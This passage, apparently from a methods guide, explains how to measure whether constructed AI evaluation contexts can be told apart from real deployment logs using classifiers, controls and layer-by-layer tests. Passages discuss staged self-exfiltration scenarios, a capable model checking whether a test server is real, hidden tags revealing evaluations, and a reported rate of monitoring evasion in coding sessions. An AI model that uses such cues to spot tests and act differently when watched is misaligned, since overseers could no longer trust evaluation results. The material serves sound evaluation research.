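A discriminator can also succeed by recognising a person or project. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from a single repository, which belongs to the company whose tool records the sessions. If a discriminator labels sessions from that repository real and everything else constructed, it is right about every constructed context and 16% of the real ones. Its accuracy is (1 + 0.16)/2 = 0.58, although it has learned nothing about how real sessions differ from constructed ones in general.

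Held-out accuracy does not expose this shortcut if the evaluator splits sessions at random, because the same project appears in both the training and held-out sets. A grouped split prevents this overlap by putting all sessions from one user, repository or source session on the same side. The accuracy estimate is then less certain, because there are fewer independent groups than contexts.

Evaluators can also limit how many sessions come from any one project. Lim and Neo calculated that a random draw of 100 sessions from their pool would have included about 31 from the dominant repository. They instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, which gave them 100 sessions from 41 repositories. A cap like this gives small projects more weight than they have in actual use, so the description of the target population should mention it.

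Constructed contexts need grouping too. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the held-out set, a discriminator may classify the held-out version using a plot it was trained on.

When constructed contexts are continuations of real sessions, putting a session and its continuation on opposite sides of the train/test split can lower the discriminator's accuracy. If the training set contains the source session, labelled real, and the held-out set contains its continuation, labelled constructed, a discriminator that has memorized the shared text will label the continuation real. The constructed contexts will then seem more realistic than they are. A source session and all its continuations should therefore go in the same set.

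Logs can also be linked in less obvious ways, such as by a shared template or repository. In the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that 39% of conversations begin with a long template shared by at least 100 conversations. One such template asks for image-generator prompts. Evaluators can remove most copies of a template or put them all on the same side of the split. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which combines SWE-chat with a second collection, reports checking that no repository name appears in both.

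### The real-versus-real control

Even when real and constructed contexts are collected carefully, they can differ in ways unrelated to construction. The evaluator should also run the test between two sets of real logs, with the same discriminator, sample sizes, context lengths and grouping. Without this control, a reader cannot tell whether an accuracy of 0.65 is higher than the test would give for two sets of real logs from the same product.

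A classifier trained to tell apart two random halves of the same logs should have an accuracy near 0.5. If it doesn't, the testing code probably has a bug, such as a file name that reveals the label. But random halves contain the same months and kinds of users, so comparing them reveals little about natural variation. To measure that variation, the evaluator needs two sets of real logs that differ in a way the real and constructed samples might also differ. For example, if the constructed contexts imitate logs from six months ago, the control should compare real logs six months apart.

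Real logs can differ greatly from one another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English opening messages in WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score that is near 1 for collections that look alike and near 0 for very different ones. The score averaged 0.54 between messages from different periods and only 0.05 between messages from different regions, such as California and Tokyo. If an evaluator compared constructed contexts based on Californian users with logs from Tokyo, a classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy even if the construction were perfect.

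If one discriminator separates September's logs from October's with an accuracy of 0.60, and another separates October's logs from constructed contexts with an accuracy of 0.72, then the total variation distance is at least 0.20 between the two months and at least 0.44 between October's logs and the constructed contexts. The 0.12 difference in accuracy does not measure the effect of construction, because the two discriminators may rely on different features.

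If both discriminators were the best possible, the total variation (TV) distance would be 0.44 between the constructed contexts and the other month's logs, and 0.20 between the two months' logs. By the triangle inequality, the TV distance between the constructed contexts and September's logs would then be between 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24 and 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.64, and the best accuracy at telling them apart would be between 0.62 and 0.82. The constructed contexts would be further from each month than the months are from each other, so the evaluator could conclude that ordinary monthly change does not account for the result.

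Sampling error weakens the conclusion somewhat. With an independent sample of 200 held-out contexts in each test, the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.047, so it is about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

If the second accuracy had been 0.61, the discriminator would have separated the constructed contexts from October's logs about as well as it separated the two months' logs. The differences could still be of another kind. September and October might differ in what users asked about, while the constructed contexts might contain tool results that no real tool would return. The evaluator would have to read the contexts to find out.

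Natural variation can be harmful. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on prompts from one group of WildChat users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, they lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on the second group's prompts. The control therefore shows how accurate the classifier is when no contexts are constructed, but an evaluator needs other evidence to decide how much difference is acceptable.

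### The warning from image collections

Computer-vision researchers have used a similar test since 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using three large image collections that researchers had hoped were diverse. Their network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty people with machine-learning experience averaged 45.4% on the same task.

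Liu and He also ran a real-versus-real control. They drew three random sets of images from a single collection and trained a network to distinguish them. It could memorise small training sets completely, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance for three sets. The high accuracy in distinguishing different collections therefore came from patterns that carry over to new images. That accuracy stayed well above chance when they blurred the images or added noise, so they concluded that low-level traces such as compression were not the main cause.

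Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that those checks had missed traces of the images' original size. The collections differ in original image size, and shrinking every image to a standard size leaves marks that depend on the original. When they gave three trained networks meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to the collection in which that size is most common. Resizing the real images in two steps, to disturb the marks, reduced accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

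In another experiment, networks saw only the difference between each image and a copy that the researchers had shrunk and enlarged again. They reached 88–89%, more than with the images themselves. (These differences also preserve fine edges in the picture, so they are not purely traces of resizing.)

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped images by content without using the collection labels, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. They take this as evidence that the collections hardly differ in content, but that conclusion is too strong because clustering finds the largest groupings in the data, which need not be the ones that distinguish the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%. The collections may well differ in content, but much less than one would infer from the 84.7% figure.

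Liu and He's control could not have revealed the problem because all its images came from one collection and had the same mix of original sizes. Conversation logs can carry similar marks. Baumann and colleagues remove names and credentials from SWE-chat before release. If the constructed contexts have not gone through the same software, a discriminator may only learn to spot redactions. Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped real sessions of more than 70,000 tokens when choosing transcripts for comparison. Applying this cutoff to only one sample would create an artificial difference in length. Both samples should go through the same export, redaction and filtering steps.

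### Which real logs are available

The best sample for most tests is the product's own private production log, which covers the right users and the current model, but few outsiders can get one. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses private coding-agent traffic from users who gave explicit consent, but the full logs remain unpublished. Other researchers depend on public or donated collections, each with its own gaps.

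| Collection | Size | Consent | Main selection problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 1-million version | 1 million chats, April 2023 to May 2024 | Users agreed in return for free access | Old models | Seegmiller and Preum |
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 sessions, to September 2026 | Developers opted in | Early adopters, few abandoned sessions | Baumann and colleagues |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 sessions, May 2025 to September 2026 | No opt-in; the logs were already public | Nearly all from one agent | Richards and colleagues |
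| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions, September 2024 to April 2026 | No opt-in for research; users had published the files | Only users who publish their chat histories | *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* |
| Donated Claude Code sessions | About 3,000 | Donors allowed internal use only | Four donors, all research fellows | Ahlqvist and colleagues |

WildChat's main weakness is its age. A discriminator can distinguish its chats from contexts built in late 2026 by how assistants wrote more than two years earlier. The larger version contains newer chats, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes those after September 2024 from its main analysis because of unusual activity.

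SWE-chat is recent but underrepresents failure. The recording tool saves a session together with the code that the user commits, so a session whose output the user abandons may never enter the collection. Baumann and colleagues rate the average recorded session at 73 out of 100 for success. If another group of sessions, making up 30% of the total, went unrecorded because users abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 51. An evaluator who builds contexts in which an agent is failing badly would find few real sessions to compare them with, and a discriminator might label such contexts constructed because they go badly.

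AgentLogs includes failed sessions, but it often lacks separate records of the instruction files and comment threads that the agent received, so an evaluator may not be able to rebuild the full prefix. The developers whose sessions it contains never agreed to this use, though the sessions were public on GitHub.

Donated sessions can be recent and complete, but if they come from only four people, a split grouped by user has only four groups to divide. Privacy conditions can also prevent others from repeating a test. For *SWE-WhatIf*, the researchers replaced credentials and identifying details on the participants' own computers, and deleted the uploaded sessions after the experiment.

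Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, a collection of 4,265 coding conversations published without the prompts, tool inputs or agent output. A discriminator could not judge the writing in these logs, but an evaluator could use such data to check features like the number of turns, including features on which the real and constructed contexts were matched, since matching hides differences in them.

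### Dangerous states with no real log

Evaluators most want to construct states that have not occurred in deployment, such as one in which an agent could copy itself to an outside server. Because no real samples of such a state exist, the accuracy of a classifier two-sample test (C2ST) for it is undefined, and collecting more ordinary logs doesn't help.

The evaluator should first check that the state is missing. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, the current release would contain about 340 such sessions, enough for a small test of some kinds of misbehaviour.

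If no real example of a dangerous state exists, the evaluator can use the same pipeline to build harmless states that do occur in deployment and compare them with logs. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 tasks for this purpose. High classifier accuracy on the harmless versions reveals faults, such as unrealistic tool output, that the dangerous version probably shares. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, since the pipeline may handle routine work well and still write an implausible emergency.

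Results disagree on how much the scenario matters. In Lim and Neo's continuations, the average win rates for three scenarios differed by at most 0.018, but the scenarios were fairly mild and the sample was small. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested coding scenarios with much higher stakes, such as a chance for the agent to copy itself. Without their improvements, these scenarios won 9% of comparisons with real transcripts for Sonnet 4.6 and 2% for Opus 4.8, while the harmless re-creations won 31% and 14%. The two experiments used different real transcripts and different lengths, and judges may distrust any alarming transcript, so the danger may explain only part of the gap. Still, the harmless version seems to be a poor predictor of how realistic the dangerous one looks.

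Another approach is to compare each component of the constructed context (the system prompt, error messages, file listings and user requests) with real ones separately, even if no log contains them in the dangerous combination. Leaving out parts of a context never raises the total variation distance (TV) between constructed and real contexts, so one unrealistic component is enough to show that the whole context is unrealistic. But components can each be realistic without fitting together. For example, a realistic password file might sit in a project that would never need one.

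The most fundamental objection is that an evaluation has to be safe. If the agent could really copy itself to an outside server, the evaluator could not responsibly run the test, so the constructed state must lack some power that the real one would have. A capable model might look for that difference, for example by checking whether the server responds as a real one would. Harmless logs and harmless constructions both lack the dangerous power, so comparing them with a discriminator cannot reveal this difference. Even an accuracy of 0.5 on harmless contexts would not show that the model is unable to tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

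## Deciding what the classifier may see

A C2ST compares only the parts of the contexts that the discriminator uses. If a discriminator uses only the users' messages and scores 0.52, it found little difference between the constructed and real messages, but the tool results, timestamps and assistant turns could still be unrealistic.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots in mental-health conversations, checked the realism of its simulated patients using only the patients' messages. The researchers cut these messages into chunks of about 20 words, turned each chunk into a numerical vector, and compared the vectors with those from 50 real conversations. The two sets overlapped substantially, and the researchers concluded that the patients were realistic. But these chunks don't show what the chatbot said or how the patient's story develops. The real conversations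 also came only from users who showed no sign of risk, while 160 of the benchmark's 200 cases involve risks such as suicide or domestic violence.

The features a classifier can see can also determine whether it detects an improvement in realism. The LessWrong post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an auditor model with a tool for writing realistic user prompts. The tool made the first user message of an audit seem more realistic to a judge, but not the whole transcript.

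### The same-view rule

By default, the discriminator should read exactly what the tested model will read. The guarantee that connects total variation distance with behaviour depends on this. A discriminator that reads less may miss something the model reacts to, while one that reads more may get its accuracy from something the model never sees, such as a file name.

The model reads the final request that the software sends it, which can differ from what a transcript viewer displays. For example, the hidden tags that Wang and colleagues found came from Inspect, an evaluation framework made by the UK AI Security Institute. When GPT-5.2 replies through one of OpenAI's interfaces, Inspect stores an identifier for the message in a separate field. If an evaluator reloads the saved log and sends it to another model as plain text, Inspect encodes the identifier and appends it to the assistant's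 turn inside a tag.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the assistant's turns, and compared its attribution rate with and without the tags. On chat logs the rate was 0.34 with the tags and 0.10 without them, a difference of more than four standard errors with about 100 logs in each condition. On coding tasks the rate was higher without the tags (0.51, compared with 0.43 with them), but chance could easily explain this, as there were only 47 sessions in each condition.

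If the software that builds the constructed contexts adds tags, reloading the real logs through it would put the same tags in both samples. This would stop the classifier from using the tags to tell the samples apart, but the constructed contexts would still differ from production, where no such tags exist. The evaluator should compare constructed requests with real requests as the production system sent them. For steps such as redaction, which change only the analyst's copy, the evaluator should process both samples identically.

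Evaluators can avoid many formatting differences by running the test inside the production software. Meridian Labs' *Dish* runs audits in real coding agents such as Claude Code. The tested model therefore receives the production system prompt, tool definitions and message format, although an auditor model still plays the user.

An evaluator has good reason to depart from the rule when locating a fault, by giving the discriminator less, one layer at a time, or when auditing the pipeline, by giving it more, such as the complete database behind a tool. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports a pipeline fault of this kind in a simulated business system. The system stored records in the order a script had generated them, so a broad query always returned the fifty most compliant ones, and an agent could not reach the records that would have tempted it to exceed its task. The results looked legitimate,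 and the researchers discovered the fault only by auditing the system for ways it might protect the agent. A discriminator that reads the whole database could detect the ordering, but evaluators should not report its accuracy as a realism score, because it would describe the pipeline.

### System prompt and tool definitions

To test one layer, the evaluator deletes everything else from both samples and trains a new discriminator on what remains. A new one is needed because a discriminator trained on whole contexts may have relied on a stronger clue elsewhere and learned little about this layer.

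Invented system prompts and tools tend to be tidier and simpler than production ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents the whole setting of a test. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from, the realism win rate, averaged across five coding scenarios, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. It also rose substantially when they supplied only the prompts and tool definitions.

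They also examined the judge's reasoning when it correctly identified the audit. With the real material, the judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" far less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. The richer environments were probably harder for the auditor to keep track of. Fixing one layer can thus damage another, so the evaluator should retest all of them afterwards.

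For this layer, the classifier reads only the text before the first user message. Many products use only a few system prompts, which a classifier can memorise, so it will score near 1.0 at telling them from any invented prompt. An ordinary file comparison finds the same differences with less computation and shows exactly where they are.

### User turns

Simulated users are often too polite and too agreeable. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained politeness markers such as "please", compared with 19.9% of human users' turns, although the conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn. *PRISM-X* (2026) rated how readily users agreed with and validated the assistant, on a scale that starts at 1. Humans averaged 1.18 and simulated users 3.41. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instructs its judge to look for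 other signs, such as simulated users merging several follow-up requests into one message or using formatting marks that the real user did not.

The evaluator can test this layer by keeping only the user's messages, separate and in order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists simple measurements that need only these messages, including the share with three words or fewer and the variation in message length within a conversation. The simulator's developer can use these measurements to explain a discriminator's score and decide what to fix.

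A classifier that sees only the user's messages cannot check whether the user reacts to the assistant as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back in 20.5% of cases after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of cases, whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the position.

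If that simulator pushed back 14% of the time regardless of what the assistant had said, its overall rate would match that of real users, given equal numbers of challenges and endorsements. A discriminator that read only user messages could not then use pushback as a clue. To test reactions, the evaluator should follow Huang's design and compare the real next message with a simulated one after the same real prefix. The discriminator also reads the prefix, but it is identical in both classes, so only the new message can reveal the source. Three other simulators in the study reacted to the assistant's stance much as real users did, so this fault depends on the simulator.

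### Assistant turns and authorship

If one model wrote the assistant's turns in the logs and another wrote them in the constructed contexts, a classifier can tell them apart by recognising the model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight models from different families had written a response. It was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. After they removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters, and words from the beginning and end of each response, it was still right 67% of the time. When they also had a model paraphrase every response first, it was right 56% of the time.

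Related models are harder to tell apart. The same classifier was between 61% and 72% accurate on pairs of Llama models, where chance is 50%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy at identifying a model's family but only 49.6% at identifying the individual model. These figures are for single responses, and a long context contains many.

Some differences that seem to come from a text's author come from the software that collected it. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) identified with 97.8% accuracy which of five deployed systems had answered a question. In part of the data, a limit on output length had cut off 83% of one system's answers mid-sentence, so he used only the first 800 characters of each answer. Formatting statistics alone still gave 95.8% accuracy. But when he held out the answers collected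 with web search on, the classifier attributed none of Grok's 120 answers to Grok.

Veyret and colleagues' study of technical-support chats shows that the choice of model for the assistant's turns can affect a realism score. When their best simulator played both the customer and the assistant, the discriminator's accuracy was 0.977. When GPT-4o mini played the assistant to the same simulated customer, accuracy rose to 1.0. A reader could easily take the second score to mean that the simulated customer was less realistic, although only the assistant had changed.

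Authorship is still a real difference under the same-view rule, because the tested model receives the same turns and can sometimes detect that it did not write them. It confounds the result when the evaluator wants to know whether the situation is realistic. The best remedy is to have the deployed model write the assistant's turns in the constructed contexts. If that is impossible, the evaluator can measure the effect by having the deployed model and the model that wrote the constructed turns each write the next turn after the same real prefixes, then training a discriminator on those new turns alone. Paraphrasing works poorly because much of the author's signal survives it and the paraphrasing model may add its own.

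### Tool results

Simulated tools tend to fail in unrealistic ways. The system in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* returned an empty list when it did not recognise a query, where a real system would report an error. It also gave identical, plausible figures for every investment portfolio. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that a baseline simulator produced generic error messages instead of the server's own error codes and formats.

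A fair test of this layer compares the real and simulated results of the same call. *MCP-Persona* took 50 real interactions with a workplace application, half of them failures, reconstructed the state the application was in before each one, and loaded that state into the simulator. Without this step, a discriminator might learn only that the real and simulated accounts contained different data.

Williams and colleagues instead gave a judge a real coding session up to a certain point and two continuations, one real and one with simulated tools. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. The result applies to one prompted judge, and a trained classifier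 might still find a difference. The continuations also came from different models, so a successful classifier might be detecting differences between the models rather than between real and simulated tools.

### Order, timing and development

A constructed session can have realistic messages in an unrealistic sequence. To test the sequence alone, the evaluator replaces each event with its type, such as "user message", "file read" or "error", and deletes the text. Time gaps belong in this test only if the tested model receives timestamps, directly or through file dates. Otherwise, the evaluator can use them to audit the pipeline. One likely fault in the sequence is where the session ends. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that even simulators trained on real messages could still improve at deciding when to end a conversation.

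Distant parts of a context must also fit together. Suppose half of the real sessions concern Python and half Java, and the project files always match the user's request. A pipeline that pairs requests with files at random gets both proportions right, so a classifier given only the user turns or only the tool results has an accuracy of 0.5. A classifier given both can reach 0.75, because half of the constructed sessions contain a mismatch.

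The most detailed evidence on how conversations develop comes from counselling. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic dialogues with 1,300 real peer-support chats, using a language model to label the emotion in each turn and the counsellor's strategy. In the real chats, 67% of help-seekers ended in a positive state, and on average they first reached low distress 56% of the way through. Positive endings were even more common in several synthetic collections. In one, 84% of conversations ended positively, and the first improvement came earlier than in the real chats.

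The researchers also measured how much the counsellor's latest move helps to predict the patient's next state when the current state is known. Some of this predictive value could arise because both speakers follow the same script, with the counsellor offering advice late in the conversation, just as the patient is due to improve. To remove this effect, they shuffled counsellor turns among moments with the same patient state and in the same fifth of the conversation, then subtracted the predictive value that remained. For the counsellor's strategy, the result was 0.039 bits in real chats and 0.007 bits in dialogues written by GPT-4o. More detailed prompts moved the start of recovery from 26% to 38% of the way through the conversation, closer to the real figure, but raised the predictive value only to 0.013 bits.

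The real conversations in these comparisons all come from one peer-support collection, while many of the synthetic dialogues imitate therapy. Demonstrations performed by human professionals also differed from that collection, with only 28% ending positively. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the type of counselling.

Gong and colleagues' labels would make good input for a discriminator between real and synthetic dialogues, although the researchers did not train one. The evaluator would replace each turn with its label, either the patient's level of distress or the counsellor's strategy, and train the discriminator on the sequences. Repeating the test after the same kind of shuffling would show how much of the accuracy depends on how the speakers respond to each other.

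### Truncation and summaries

Many classifiers cannot read a long context in full, so the test covers only the part they read. The strongest discriminator that Veyret and colleagues used reads up to 8,192 tokens, which is enough for short support chats but only about 4% of a 200,000-token agent session. If the evaluator keeps the beginning of the session, much of that text may be a system prompt copied from production, which will make the session look very realistic. Keeping the end preserves the turns that probably matter most for the model's next action, but loses the earlier facts that those turns might contradict.

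A safer approach is to test windows from several positions and report the results for each. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly removed the first, middle or last third of agent transcripts to see which parts help a judge compare models' capabilities. This usually made little difference, though in cybersecurity tasks removing the last third clearly increased the judge's error. Evidence of construction may be less evenly spread, since one impossible tool result can reveal that a session was constructed.

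Summaries fit more of the session into the window, but the summarising model rewrites both samples in its own style, which removes typing errors, formatting and most signs of authorship. An evaluator can therefore use summaries to test whether the events are plausible, but not whether the full text is. If the product itself summarises early turns when the context fills up, the classifier should read that summary too, because the tested model does.

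### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator builds 1,000 coding-agent sessions, using the production system prompt but a different model as the assistant, and compares them with 1,000 deployment logs. The evaluator trains the classifier on half of each sample and tests it on the other half, so each accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.016 if the sessions are independent. The control column compares logs from two different months. In every row after the first, the evaluator removes hidden tags.

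| What the discriminator reads | Real versus constructed | Real versus real |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request as sent | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| The whole request without hidden tags | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| System prompt and tool definitions only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| User turns only | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Assistant turns only | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Tool results only | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Event types in order only | 0.58 | 0.53 |
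| First 8,000 tokens only | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Everything except assistant turns | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Everything except tool results | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| The whole request, rebuilt with the deployed model as assistant | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The rebuilt request except tool results | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A discriminator that reads only the tool results scores 0.76, so they differ detectably from real ones. Removing them from the original sessions lowers accuracy by only 0.01 because the assistant's style was already enough to classify nearly every session. Once the deployed model writes the assistant's turns, removing the tool results lowers accuracy from 0.82 to 0.67. The evaluator should therefore work on the tool simulator next. An evaluator who had tested only the first 8,000 tokens would have seen a score of 0.55 and might not have repaired anything.

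## Choosing a classifier and checking its strength

A classifier may receive all the relevant information in a context and still fail to use it. A weak classifier makes constructed contexts look more realistic than they are, so an evaluator who hopes for a score near 0.5 has an incentive to stop improving it early. Bischoff and colleagues warn that people can get a low score by putting too little work into the classifier.

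### How a weak classifier hides a difference

In their test case, the researchers fitted a single normal distribution to data from a mixture of several, then trained networks to tell the two apart. The networks scored about 0.5, although 0.65 was possible. The fitted distribution has the same mean and spread as the data, so the two differ only in shape. A network ends up guessing if it has too few units to represent the irregular boundary between them, or if it is larger but has too few examples to learn where the boundary is.

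A simple classifier can miss a clear difference between simulated and real users. Suppose half of the real users write about 5 words per message and the other half about 55, while a simulated user always writes about 30. Both groups average about 30 words. Logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, gives length a single positive or negative weight. The best weight here is close to zero, so the classifier does about as well as chance. A classifier that can learn the rule "medium length means constructed" would be right every time.

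The amount of data needed depends on the kind of difference. In a two-dimensional example, Bischoff and colleagues' classifier detected no difference with 50 points from each distribution, and its accuracy was stable by about 1,000. In another experiment, the distributions differed only in the average of one feature. With 10,000 points, the classifier consistently detected the shift even when the data had 1,000 features, while the other distance measures they tried did not. So a classifier can find one clear fault among many irrelevant details more easily than a complicated fault in a small sample.

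### Four kinds of classifier for long text

The simplest useful classifier counts words and short phrases and uses logistic regression to give each a weight. It accepts contexts of any length, trains in seconds, and can often learn something from a few hundred examples. The evaluator can also read the weights to see which words and phrases distinguish constructed contexts from real ones. But word counts discard almost all information about order. They also miss faulty combinations of ordinary parts, such as a request about Python paired with a Java project, if each word is as common in constructed contexts as in real ones.

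A classifier can detect differences that a comparison of a few averages would miss. *AutoSim* (2026), which measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones in conversational search, reports both kinds of result. Its averages include words per message and the rate of polite phrases. A developer can easily write such targets into a simulator's prompt and meet them without making the messages realistic in other ways. According to the paper, matching a few numbers is not enough to get simulated messages past a classifier.

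A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is convenient for numeric features such as message lengths and counts of tool calls or errors because it needs almost no tuning. In *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) drew 300 points from each of two distributions with five features. No single feature differed between the samples, but two features were strongly correlated in one of them. The forest detected the difference, and its importance scores identified those two features. The researchers still recommend a kernel test, which compares how similar items are within each sample and between the samples, when the difference is mostly in how features combine. Forests did best when individual features differed, even if only a few did.

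A second option is to train a simple classifier on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so the classifier does not have to learn the language from the evaluator's data. It can pick up differences in topic, tone and general behaviour even when they are expressed in many different words. Mehri and colleagues' classifier separated real from simulated users at least 90% of the time. They used 5,000 embeddings of each kind, trained on 80% of the data and averaged the results over five random splits.

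But embeddings lose detail, and Bischoff and colleagues point out that different distributions can look identical after embedding. The loss is worse for long contexts if the evaluator embeds each turn and averages the results. In a session of 400 turns, one impossible tool result contributes 1/400 of the average and will probably go unnoticed. It helps to score each turn separately and give the classifier the most suspicious scores as well as the average.

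Fine-tuned encoders keep more of the text. An encoder is a fairly small language model that reads a whole passage and produces a label or a score, and fine-tuning adjusts the entire network to the task. The encoder can learn from word order and from whether a message fits the one before it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes an encoder with 395 million parameters trained on 3,200 real and 3,200 simulated conversations. An encoder's main limitation is that it cannot read text outside its window. Even if an evaluator combines the scores of several windows, the encoder cannot detect a contradiction between passages in two distant windows.

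The fourth option is to fine-tune a large language model that can read far more text at once. In principle it can find everything the other classifiers find, as well as contradictions between distant turns. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) did this in *DIAL* for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. Their discriminator has 8 billion parameters and gives a probability after every user message, which shows how evidence builds up. For one version of their simulated user, accuracy rose from 52.8% at the first turn to 70.3% at the fifth and 79.5% at the tenth.

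Each discriminator was trained on only 1,600 sessions, so a large pretrained model can evidently learn from a sample of that size, though more data might still help. The inputs were also much shorter than an agent session of 200,000 tokens. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a discriminator on whole sessions of that length. Doing so would take much more computing power, and a model that can read a long context may not use all of it.

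It makes sense to start with word counts and move to stronger classifiers if the accuracy is low. If word counts give 0.95 accuracy, a larger model can improve the score only slightly, but it may help find other faults once the evaluator has fixed the obvious ones.

### The Orange study

The most detailed comparison of classifiers on conversations is the study of technical-support chats at Orange by Veyret and colleagues. They had more than 97,000 real conversations between customers and human advisers, averaging 20 turns. To simulate such chats, they fine-tuned six language models of at most about a billion parameters on most of these conversations, and prompted gpt-4o-mini as a seventh simulator. The simulators played the customer and the adviser from descriptions that gpt-4o-mini also wrote for each conversation.

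The researchers trained three discriminators for each simulator, on equal shares of real and synthetic data. The first was a fine-tuned encoder with at most 140 million parameters. The second used logistic regression on counts of one- to three-word phrases. The third used the same method after a model translated the text into polite English. The table shows their accuracies.

| Simulator | One turn: encoder | One turn: words | One turn: translated words | Whole conversation: encoder | Whole conversation: words | Whole conversation: translated words |
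|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 0.636 | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Qwen 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.779 | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Llama 1B | 0.800 | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Qwen 0.5B, base | 0.860 | 0.792 | 0.769 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
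| gpt-4o-mini | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the encoder, at most 0.07 behind on single turns and 0.03 behind on whole conversations. Part of the encoder's lead on single turns may come from its input, which included the conversation up to that turn, while the word-count classifiers received only the turn itself. The choice of classifier still affected which model ranked as hardest to detect. On whole conversations, it was the instruction-tuned Qwen model with the encoder and Gemma with the plain word-count classifier.

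The turn and conversation scores come from different setups, so the increase from 0.636 to 0.986 for Gemma is not due to length alone. In the conversation test, the simulator also played the adviser. A discriminator could therefore use the adviser's messages as well, and the simulator had to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

The researchers also asked 16 volunteers from the company to compare pairs of whole conversations without knowing which were real. The volunteers cast 333 votes on realism, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Real conversations scored 1111, the instruction-tuned Qwen model 1103, Llama 992, Gemma 947 and gpt-4o-mini 845. On the standard Elo scale, the gap between real conversations and Qwen's means that volunteers would pick the real one about 51% of the time. The encoder also ranked Qwen as the most realistic of these four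 simulators and gpt-4o-mini as the least. Gemma came third of the four, although all three discriminators had rated its single turns the most convincing.

The encoder classified Qwen's conversations correctly 97.7% of the time, while people could hardly tell them from real ones. One explanation is that the encoder detected real differences that people miss. It was trained on a large labelled sample, whereas the volunteers had read three real conversations as examples. Suppose 60% of real customers say goodbye and 95% of simulated ones do. A reader has no reason to suspect any particular goodbye, but a classifier can learn to treat it as weak evidence and combine it with many other clues.

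Alternatively, the classifiers may have relied on irrelevant cues. The translation test is evidence against their relying on spelling or tone, but translation preserves other features, such as names, numbers and the length of the conversation. The company had also replaced personal details with invented ones. In one real conversation in the paper, an adviser tells a customer that something depends on "your 68, chemin de Dumas", apparently because the software that replaced the details had mistaken an ordinary phrase for an address. The simulators learned from text with such errors and may reproduce them at a different rate, which a classifier could detect.

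The raters' votes may also have been unreliable. They covered ten pairings of the four simulators and the real conversations, so if they were evenly spread, only about 33 compared Qwen's conversations with real ones. A win rate based on 33 votes has a standard error of about 0.09, so a true preference of 60% for the real conversations could easily go undetected. The Elo ratings also use the other pairings, which reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Not all the volunteers were experts in technical support, and misplaced addresses may have made the real conversations look odd.

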